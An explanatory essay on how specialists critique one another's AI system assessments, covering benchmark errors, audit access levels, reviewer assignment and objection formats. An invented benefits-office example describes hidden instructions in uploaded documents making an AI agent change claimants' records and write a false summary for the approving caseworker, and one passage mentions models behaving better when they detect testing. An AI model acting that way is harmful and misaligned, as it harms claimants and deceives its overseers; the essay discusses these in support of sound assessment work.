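# Cross-expert critique of AI system assessments

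## AI system assessments and the errors they contain

An AI system assessment is a structured judgement of a system's risks, or of its fitness for some use, that informs a decision. Companies, governments and outside specialists all write them, and one system often gets several, each from a different field. A security team tries to break the system, a governance specialist looks at who is accountable for it, and a safety engineer works out how it could hurt someone. In cross-expert critique, one of these specialists reads another's report and points out what is wrong or missing. This is useful only if the reports contain errors that could change a decision. Recent reviews of the tests these reports rely on have found many errors, some of them large.

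### Who assesses AI systems, and for which decisions

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that people often use auditing, impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) interchangeably. Red-teaming alone can mean an open search for unforeseen harms or a test of one particular safeguard, and those call for different testers. Assessment is the broadest of these terms and covers all the others. An assessor is the person, team or AI model that writes an assessment report from one field of expertise.

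Developers have the best access to their own models, and at release they often publish some of their evaluation results in a document called a system card. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and new ways of probing a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, though the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The US government also tests models and has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

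Organisations that use AI systems in their own work also have to assess them. A housing office, for example, has to decide whether a tool suits its own applicants, and the developer can't make that decision for it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that most guidance on AI risk management is for organisations to use internally. They designed a procedure for outsiders and tried it on two tools, one that tags documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

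The decisions vary with the assessor's client. A developer whose model turns out to be good at hacking or biology might make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer might disclose that or postpone the release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The housing office could use the tool for all applicants or only some, send it back for repair, or refuse it.

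### Three reports on one system

Suppose the housing office commissions a report on its tool from each of three fields. The reports might look like this.

| Field | Question | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Can someone extract applicants' data or tamper with the rankings? | Attacking the tool; inspecting code and access rights | Attacks that worked, attacks that failed, access logs |
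| Governance | Who answers for the tool's decisions, and does its use comply with law and policy? | Interviews; reading policies and contracts | Records of who approved what, and on what grounds |
| Safety engineering | How could a fault in the tool lead to harm, and what would stop it? | Tracing hazards from cause to consequence; testing failures | Failure rates and hazard analyses, sometimes within a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) |

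Even if all of these reports are accurate, the office could still go wrong by using one to answer a question that only another addresses. A security team that finds no way to break in has learned nothing about the risk that an authorised caseworker will follow a bad ranking. Governance reports have a similar limit. Kim and colleagues examine both the process behind a system and its outcomes, on the premise that good process shapes good behaviour, but they say they did not test for a causal link. So a tidy approval record is weak evidence about how the tool ranks people. They also cite the researcher Jakob Mökander's observation that work on auditing companies' processes and work on auditing the technology itself are both flourishing, but with little dialogue between them.

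### Kinds of error

A factual error is a false statement about something checkable, such as a wrong answer in the key to a physics test. A faulty measure is a test or metric that doesn't measure what the assessor intends it to, such as a coding test that fails a working program because a function has an unexpected name.

An omission is a risk, fact or affected group that the report should have covered but did not. If the housing tool does much worse on people who apply in a second language, and the report gives only one accuracy figure for all applicants, it has omitted that difference. An overclaim is a conclusion stated more strongly than its evidence allows. Someone who runs two models once each and declares one better because it scored one point higher has overclaimed, even if that model is better.

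A scope error occurs when a conclusion is about a different system, use or period from the one the decision is about. These errors are easy to make with AI models because so much depends on the software around them. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on a well-known coding test, that in February 2026 it upgraded the tools, test environments and usage limits it gives to models, and that their scores improved significantly. Using a model's old score to judge it with the new tools would be a scope error.

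A fault can belong to more than one of these kinds. The wrong answer in the physics key, for example, is a factual error and also makes the test a faulty measure.

### Right answers marked wrong

SWE-bench Verified, the coding test on Epoch AI's page, is also the best-documented case of a faulty measure. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from an older, sloppier one, with three software engineers independently checking each problem.

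OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of problems in the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required one particular implementation. For instance, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

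That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if the other 362 have no errors. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark flawed, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, perhaps using a different definition of error. By either estimate, many flawed problems had got past their three reviewers.

A model that knew only the problem descriptions should struggle to get much past 84% on such a test. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that has since stopped testing new models, showed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's explanation for such scores, that models have seen some of the problems and answers in training, is plausible. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. So the same benchmark could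 understate one model's ability and overstate another's. These errors also matter for safety decisions, because OpenAI tracks autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks from its models.

Experts' answer keys have also contained errors. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and gave them to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the physicists who had supplied those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions when the team went back to them. Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases.

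Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for assessment errors in six physics benchmarks. Faculty and graduate researchers, each working in their own subfield, classified apparent failures as errors by the model, errors by the grader or errors in the benchmark. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, they attributed only four of 152 audited failures to the model.

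In the headline result, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. But the original score covered 202 questions, and the corrected one covers 116. The model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the audit and 91 after, so the whole gain comes from excluding questions and is only as sound as the reasons for excluding them. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The experts kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grading procedure throughout, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

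### Errors in the other direction

OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had trouble solving, and Ansari and colleagues did much the same on four of their six benchmarks. An audit like that can find right answers that a grader rejected, but finding wrong answers that a grader accepted requires reviewing the answers that passed as well.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR paid maintainers of three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The sample covers only 95 of the 500 problems, so the result is far from conclusive. Still, a company that chooses a coding tool by its score could be badly disappointed. Evaluators looking for dangerous skills have the opposite worry, that a broken test will hide one.

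Overclaims are harder to count, since that means comparing each conclusion with its support. The largest attempt is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences. They found a weakness of some kind in almost all of them. They examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of it. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell a real difference between models from noise.

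Those percentages are somewhat uncertain, since agreement averaged 0.524 when a second expert coded 46 of the papers again, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But even with a generous allowance for disagreement among the coders, only a minority of the papers would show good statistical practice. A conclusion that lacks a statistical test may still be true, though it is less well supported than it looks.

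All of these cases concern benchmarks, which are only one part of an assessment and probably the easiest to check, because there is usually a right answer to compare with. When an assessment omits something, there is no wrong number for a reader to notice.

### The September 2026 pledge

Outside assessment is about to become more common, at least in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on the safety of advanced AI. Under it, companies should have internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord has no legal weight (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), and it does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards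 they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

It isn't clear what the auditors will assess. In September their task was to judge whether a company's control and monitoring systems work as intended, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. By 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month, the White House was describing the job as monitoring "model safety", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditing a company's controls and testing its model are different assessments, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

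Evaluators themselves doubt how much their tests can show. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative beyond the test setting. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Evaluators can also get too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with Astra before its release and got four, although a voluntary standard in the field suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Independence is another problem. The consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's products. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce nonetheless counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.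 That seems right, and it is a reason to have someone check the evaluations.

In a directional critique, one named assessor, the critic, reviews the report of another, the author, and lists objections, each alleging one fault. A false objection is an objection to something that was correct. A governance specialist's review of a security report is one critique, and the security specialist's review of the governance report is a separate one, which may go quite differently. In a second independent assessment, by contrast, the new assessor examines the system without reading the first report. If the two assessments disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or where. In a group discussion, the assessors revise their views together, and it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards who raised a point or why it was dropped. A vote records the assessors' conclusions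 but not their reasons. "Directional critique" is not an established term, and people who do something similar mostly call it review, as METR does when it examines developers' risk reports.

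## How a directional critique is set up

Once several specialists have agreed to assess the same system and review one another's work, whoever commissioned them has to decide when they may talk to each other, who reviews whom, what evidence a critic can see, what an objection must contain and how the author answers it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from scientific peer review and expert forecasting, so it applies only imperfectly to AI assessments.

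### Separate first reports

Each assessor should finish a first report before reading anyone else's. If the governance specialist reads the security draft first and reaches the same view, the client can't tell whether the two assessors reached it independently or one followed the other.

Experts do follow one another, even when they have little reason to. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, asked faculty at seven US medical schools to score research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to other reviewers. The faculty changed their own scores 47% of the time. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review, describes an analysis of two grant competitions run this way. Many reviewers kept their original scores, but those who changed them almost always moved toward the invented scores, and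 reviewers moved away in only 2 of 761 cases.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a well-tried method for keeping first judgements separate. Each participant looks into a question and privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and how likely the true value is to fall within that range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The participants then discuss their reasons, clear up misunderstandings and each make a second private estimate. The facilitator averages these second estimates, so the participants don't have to reach agreement.

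Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried this with 76 people who knew the Great Barrier Reef to varying degrees. The researchers asked them to estimate future outcomes there, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish, and later compared the answers with what happened. Of the 44 participants who revised any of their best estimates after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical participant improved on 67% of the estimates they changed, but for the group averages the figure was only 52%, barely better than chance. The study had no group that revised its estimates without a discussion, so some of the gain may have come from participants reconsidering their answers.

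Some corrections were large. One participant realised during the discussion that their prediction of 60 starfish per survey tow was a mistake and changed it to 0.6, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Discussion does less well when its purpose is to reach a consensus. In a Finnish trial that Boudreau describes, two panels scored the same 65 grant proposals. Their consensus scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26% of the proposals. When the researchers instead averaged the scores that reviewers had given before the discussion, the panels differed by that much for only 14%. The two methods tied on another measure of agreement. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since two panels can agree on a wrong score.

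Cross-expert critique can borrow the first part of IDEA, the private judgement, but it has to replace the averaging, because a security report can't be averaged with a governance report. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022) propose a similar process for journals, in which reviewers write out their reasoning before sharing it, then question one another's reasoning without being forced into a consensus. They acknowledge that no one yet knows how far the benefits seen in other settings would carry over to peer review.

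The assessors should all start with the same exact description of the system, which gives the model version, the tools it can use, and the safeguards that are switched on. If the security assessors test one configuration and the governance assessors review another, they will spend much of the later argument talking about different systems.

### Who reviews whom

A group of n assessors allows n(n−1) directional critiques, since each assessor can review the n−1 others. Three assessors allow six critiques, and five allow twenty. A ring, in which each assessor reviews the next and the last reviews the first, needs only n critiques.

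| Assessors | Critiques in every direction | Critiques in a ring | Share of directions the ring covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 1/4 |

The last column also gives the chance that a randomly drawn ring includes any particular critique. Suppose the most important objection would come from the security assessor's critique of the governance report. With five assessors, a random ring leaves that critique out three times in four, and the client then depends on the governance report's one critic to spot the same fault. However, the ring saves a lot of specialists' time. At two working days per critique, it would take ten days, compared with forty for all twenty critiques.

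The direction of a critique matters because critics from different fields look for different things. A governance critic reading a security report asks who gets hurt when an attack succeeds, who is accountable for it, and whether the risk rating fits the client's intended use. A security critic reading a governance report asks whether the controls it describes would work against someone trying to defeat them.

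The two critics also bring different material. A governance specialist who follows the procedure of Kim and colleagues will have interviewed people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects, and will have a matrix showing who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life. A security tester is unlikely to have the interviews or the matrix, and the governance specialist is unlikely to have tried to break into the system.

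A client who can't afford critiques in every direction can order them only where one report depends on another. If the governance specialist's conclusion depends on a human approval step, the security specialist should review the governance report. If the safety engineer uses an attack rate from the security report in a hazard analysis, the engineer should review the security report, and the security specialist should check how the engineer used the rate.

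This puts the effort where a mistake would spread furthest, but it works only for dependencies that somebody has noticed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes several that are easy to miss. A company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) exposed on an internal server. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards. Components that are each safe alone may also be unsafe when combined. The paper calls it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about one part but wrongly treats it as sufficient for judging the whole. An author who makes this error won't list the missing part as a dependency, because they haven't thought of it.

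Conference organisers also worry that two people who review each other can trade favours. Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021) found in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* that standard methods of matching reviewers to papers put 20% or more of reviewers into such pairs. A big conference can avoid these pairs with little loss in match quality. When the AI conference AAAI barred them in 2021, the overall quality of its matches fell by just 0.01%, according to Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2022) in *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment*.

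A client with three assessors has no such pool to draw on. If every assessor reviews every other, all the reviews are mutual. A ring, in which each assessor reviews the next, avoids mutual pairs but still forms a loop of three. Assessors have less to gain than conference authors, who want their papers accepted, but they may expect to meet again on the next contract. As Jecmen and colleagues point out, people can also return favours outside the process, and a ban on mutual reviews does not stop a reviewer from trying to undermine a rival's work. A partial remedy is for all the critics to submit their objections simultaneously, before any of them has read the critique of their own report, so that they cannot use their objections to retaliate.

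With three assessors, all six critiques seem worth the money. With five, a sensible compromise is to cover every known dependency and then add critiques until each report has at least one critic. How much a second critic of a report adds depends on how much the two critics' findings overlap.

### What each critic may see

Some information does more harm than good if a critic sees it early. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues had 133 novice reviewers each assess a machine-learning paper, and told some of them that another venue had rejected it. Those reviewers gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Experienced specialists may be less easily influenced, but it is easy to withhold the other critics' objections, and any earlier verdict on the report, until a critic has submitted a critique.

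Hiding the author's name is less useful. Marcoci and colleagues favour anonymous judgements to stop people deferring to high-status colleagues, but if a team has only one security specialist, everyone knows who wrote the security report.

The critic also has to be able to follow the report. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends that evaluators describe each evaluation separately, including how they drew out the model's abilities, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. Without that, a critic from another field can do little more than question the tone of the conclusions.

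It is harder to decide how much of the underlying evidence to disclose. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support given the auditors' time and access. The levels are meant for whole companies at the forefront of AI, and their cost figures are rough guesses, but the levels show what an assessor could and couldn't find out at each one.

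| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions from outside, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
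| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; favourable results picked from a larger set; policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
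| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, well short of the weeks that even AAL-1 usually involves.

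The level matters to a critic because a claim may need evidence from a deeper level of access than the evidence offered for it. For example, a critic with AAL-1 access can check the claim "a caseworker approves every change" by confirming that the written policy requires this and that managers believe it happens. Finding out whether caseworkers actually do it requires logs and interviews with them, which need AAL-2 access. A critic with less access than the author can still catch an overclaim by comparing the conclusion with the evidence in the report, but can't check that evidence.

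A workable rule is that a critic may see whatever the author relied on for the claim being challenged, rather than everything the author had. For a claim about 200 attacks, the critic could see the attack logs and the rules for counting an attack as a success, but not the model's weights.

Companies will sometimes resist even this, often with good reason, since attack logs show how to attack the system. Brundage and colleagues suggest compromises, such as letting a few people read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having different auditors examine different parts of the operation, but this conflicts with cross-expert critique because it can prevent the governance critic from seeing the security evidence. A go-between with clearance could help by using the logs to answer a precise written question from the critic. If a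 company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say, auditors should draw an unfavourable inference. The critic should at least record the refusal next to the claim it left unchecked.

### The form of an objection

A critique works better as an itemised list, where each objection covers one fault and has the same five entries, than as the free-form letter most journal reviewers write. Authors can answer a letter selectively, and it is hard to count afterwards how many of its complaints were right.

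- **The claim, quoted.** Without the exact words, the author can defend a milder claim than the one in the report. For an omission there are no words to quote, so the critic quotes the conclusion that the missing matter would change.
- **The kind of error.** This is a factual error, a faulty measure, an omission, an overclaim or a scope error. Naming it tells the author what sort of repair would do: an overclaim may need only a weaker sentence, whereas a faulty measure may need a new test.
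- **The evidence.** A critic who doesn't have to produce any can raise doubts about everything at no cost, and the author loses days dealing with false objections.
- **The severity.** The useful measure is whether the fault, if real, could change the decision. METR grades its objections for severity, too. Otherwise a wrong date and a missing victim look alike on the list.
- **What would settle it.** This could be a test, a document or a count. If the critic can't think of anything, the disagreement is probably about values, such as how much risk to claimants is acceptable, and more evidence won't end it.

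The main reason to use a template like this is that other people can check and count what the critic produces. It may not make critics more perceptive. Boudreau finds that checklists and prompts in peer review have had modest and uneven effects, and two randomised trials in which journals reminded reviewers about reporting guidelines found no improvement in the papers.

### An invented example, in both directions

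In this made-up example, a public office wants to use an AI agent to advise people who claim benefits. The agent can also change their records, for instance when someone moves house.

The security team attacks the agent 200 times on a test copy of the database, mostly by hiding instructions in documents that a claimant might upload. Three attacks succeed. The team reports a success rate of 1.5% and rates the agent "low risk".

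The governance critic accepts the arithmetic but asks for the logs of the three successful attacks. In each one, the agent altered a claimant's record. One attack changed the bank account for payments, another added an adult to the household, and the third marked a claim as withdrawn. The critic then checks the office's procedures and finds no way for a claimant to appeal a change made by the agent, so a person could lose a month's rent without recourse. The security team had rated how often attacks work but had not assessed how they affect people.

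The governance critic might well overlook two other weaknesses in the same rating. The 1.5% is a rate per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 46 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. The estimate also rests on only three successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. A second security specialist would probably have raised both points, which is a reason not to let critique from another field replace review within the field.

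In the reverse critique, the security critic examines the governance specialist's claim that the risk of wrongful changes is acceptable because a caseworker approves every change before it takes effect. The critic asks how someone would get past the caseworker. The caseworker approves a short summary written by the agent and rarely opens the underlying document. Hidden instructions that can make the agent change a bank account can also make it describe the change as a corrected postcode.

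| Entry | Governance critic on the security report | Security critic on the governance report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim quoted | "3 of 200 attacks succeeded: low risk." | "A caseworker approves every change." |
| Kind of error | Omission: harm to claimants, who have no route of appeal | Overclaim: approval on paper, taken as protection against attack |
| Evidence | Logs of the three successes; the office's procedures | The approval screen; a demonstration in which the agent's summary is false |
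| Severity | Could change the decision | Could change the decision |
| What would settle it | A working route of appeal, or proof that staff can find and reverse such changes in time | A trial that mixes false changes with real ones and counts how many caseworkers stop |

The two reports also contradict each other. The governance specialist writes that a caseworker approves every change, but the security team found that three attacks altered records. If the security team switched off the approval step for its tests, its 1.5% describes an agent that the office doesn't plan to use, and applying the figure to the real one is a scope error. If the step was on, someone approved all three changes, and the governance specialist's main safeguard has already failed three times. The security team could say whether the step was on, but somebody has to read both reports to know to ask.

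The office would have learned only half of this from a one-way critique. If governance alone had done a review, the office might have set up an appeals desk and gone ahead, still confident that caseworkers would catch nearly everything. If security alone had done one, the office might have redesigned the approval screen but left claimants with no remedy for anything that still got through.

### The author's reply

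The author needs a chance to answer because critics make mistakes too. In the benefits example, the security author might reply that claimants can already appeal to a tribunal. If that's true, part of the objection was false, and a client who had seen only the critique would have paid for an appeals desk it didn't need. The governance critic might answer that the tribunal hears appeals against the office's decisions but not against changes to a record, and they could settle that by checking the text of the law.

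The author can respond to each objection by accepting it and correcting the report, disputing it with evidence, or conceding the fact but arguing that the conclusion still holds. The critic then replies once, either withdrawing the objection or explaining why it stands. Limiting the exchange to one round keeps either side from winning by outlasting the other, though a new test result might justify a second round.

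*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes the evidence on the usefulness of replies as mixed and mentions frequent complaints that reviewers don't change their scores enough in response. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers who had given very good scores lowered them 64% of the time after seeing other reviewers' scores, but those who had given very bad scores raised them only 24% of the time. If critics behave similarly, they will be slow to withdraw false objections, so a critic should have to give a reason for maintaining an objection.

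Status can also distort the exchange. In the same experiment, the most highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than others did, so an eminent author who rejects a critique may just be someone who rarely changes their mind. Reviewers showed no significant preference for scores attributed to their own discipline, which is encouraging for cross-expert critique. But they saw only scores, which may be easier to accept from a stranger than an argument that one's own report is wrong.

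Brundage and colleagues would give audited companies a similar right of reply, at fixed points and under controls that stop them from steering the result. A company could correct factual errors in a draft and respond to preliminary conclusions. Where appropriate, the final record would include its responses and the auditors' answers. Any remaining disputes would go to something like arbitration.

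Authors and critics should keep the same kind of record. If the security author changes "low risk" to "medium risk" after a phone call without recording why, the person deciding about the benefits agent won't learn that the problem was the missing appeal, and may try to fix it by blocking a few more attacks. That person should receive the original wording, the objection, the reply and the critic's final response, regardless of who can overrule whom.

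## Why a reviewer from another field finds different errors

A client who can afford two critics for a security report could hire two security specialists, or one security specialist and one governance specialist. The governance specialist will probably miss most of the technical errors, so the mixed pair isn't obviously better. Which pair finds more errors depends on how many each critic misses and how often both miss the same ones.

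### How much one reviewer misses

Medical journals have measured how many errors reviewers find by deliberately putting known faults, called seeded errors, into papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

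*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Some reviewers had training after the first paper, but it helped very little. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may improve error detection only slightly.

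Reviewers who didn't reject the paper found even fewer errors than those who did, so the main explanation can't be that reviewers stopped looking once they had enough to reject it, though some may have. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, so the problem doesn't seem to be that planted errors are unusually subtle. Paid critics who can see the underlying evidence might do better than volunteers with a manuscript, but there's little reason to expect them to find nearly everything.

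Some major errors in the BMJ papers were much easier to spot than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which over 60% of those who rejected the papers spotted. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers for errors to do with a study's context. If all the major errors had been equally easy to spot, and reviewers had found them independently, three reviewers together would have found about 64% and seven about 90%. Seven reviewers who all notice the randomisation and all overlook the context would find far fewer.

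### What a second critic adds

Suppose one critic finds a particular error with probability p₁ and another finds it with probability p₂. The probability that both miss it is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their detections. It is zero if knowing that one critic found an error says nothing about whether the other did. It is positive if they tend to find the same errors and negative if each tends to find what the other misses.

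If the first critic finds 40% of errors and the second finds 30%, the results look like this.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | At least one finds | Gain from the second critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 35% | 65% | 25 points |
| 0 | 42% | 58% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 53% | 47% | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 60% | 40% | none |

The second critic finds 30% of the errors in every row. At a correlation of 0.8, about the highest possible with these detection rates, the first critic has already found everything the second one finds. Lowering the correlation from 0 to −0.3 helps about as much as replacing the second critic with someone who finds 40% of the errors.

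The errors critics find can be correlated even if the critics never talk to each other. Suppose a report has 50 technical errors and 50 governance errors. A security critic finds 60% of the technical errors and 20% of the governance errors, and a governance critic does the reverse, so each finds 40 errors alone. Two security critics, reading separately, would together find 42 technical errors and 18 governance errors, for a total of 60. One critic from each field would together find 34 of each, for a total of 68. The correlation is about 0.17 for the two security critics and −0.17 for the mixed pair, because critics from the two fields find different errors easy to spot.

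The mixed pair finds eight more errors overall but eight fewer technical errors. If a missed technical error could let an attacker into the benefits database, and the governance errors are mostly missing signatures, the client should hire the second security critic. The case for hiring a reviewer from another field therefore depends on whether the errors insiders overlook are important enough to change the decision.

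### Estimating the errors nobody found

Comparing two critics' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose the first critic finds 12 real errors, the second finds 9, and 4 are on both lists. The first critic found 4 of the second critic's 9, so a reasonable guess is that the first critic found four-ninths of all the errors in the report. That would make the total 12 × 9 ÷ 4 = 27. The critics have found 12 + 9 − 4 = 17 different errors, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

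With so few shared errors, the estimate is very rough. If the critics had 5 errors in common instead of 4, the estimated number of unfound errors would be about 6, and with 3 in common it would be 18. Someone also has to remove false objections first, then decide whether differently worded objections are about the same error. False objections usually appear on only one list, so they inflate the estimated total. The client can reasonably conclude that several errors remain, and perhaps pay for another critic, but shouldn't put "10 unfound errors" in a risk register.

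The method needs the critics to read independently. A second critic who has seen the first list may agree with errors they would not have found alone, which makes the estimate too low. A conscientious second critic might instead skip everything already on the list, which makes the estimate too high. This is another reason for critics to submit their objections at the same time.

Even when critics read separately, shared blind spots can make the estimate badly wrong. If a report has 100 errors and the two critics from the table find 40 and 30 of them, a correlation of 0.5 would give them about 23 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 52. Since the critics have found 47 different errors, only 5 seem to remain, when the true number is 53. The large overlap makes the critics look thorough, but it arises because both found the easy errors.

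A whole profession may share some blind spots. A preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress, covering 45 reviewers and 12 articles, found that the BMJ's review process dealt well with errors in how a study was done but was much worse at recognizing problems in the "mental model" behind it. Comparing two critics' lists will not reveal a kind of error that neither can see.

Critics from different fields can instead make the estimate too high. The security and governance critics in the earlier example would each find 40 errors but share only 12, which gives an estimated total of 133 instead of 100. Estimating the technical and governance errors separately corrects the total in this example, but in a real report each group might contain too few errors for a reliable estimate.

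### Whether different roles find different errors

The numbers in the security and governance example are invented and based on the assumption that people from different fields find different errors. Software engineers have tested a version of this idea called perspective-based reading. Inspectors all read the same document, but each takes the role of someone who will have to use it. The tester writes test cases from it, the designer sketches a design, and the user writes out how they would operate the system. Doing this work forces them to notice gaps. For example, a tester who has to write a test for "the system must respond quickly" will soon notice that the document doesn't say how quickly.

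In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili and colleagues had professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center look for defects in requirements documents, using both their usual method and perspective-based reading. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, perspective-based reading did better. It helped more with generic documents, such as one for a cash machine, than with the kind NASA produced. Perhaps the developers' usual method already suited the documents they knew best.

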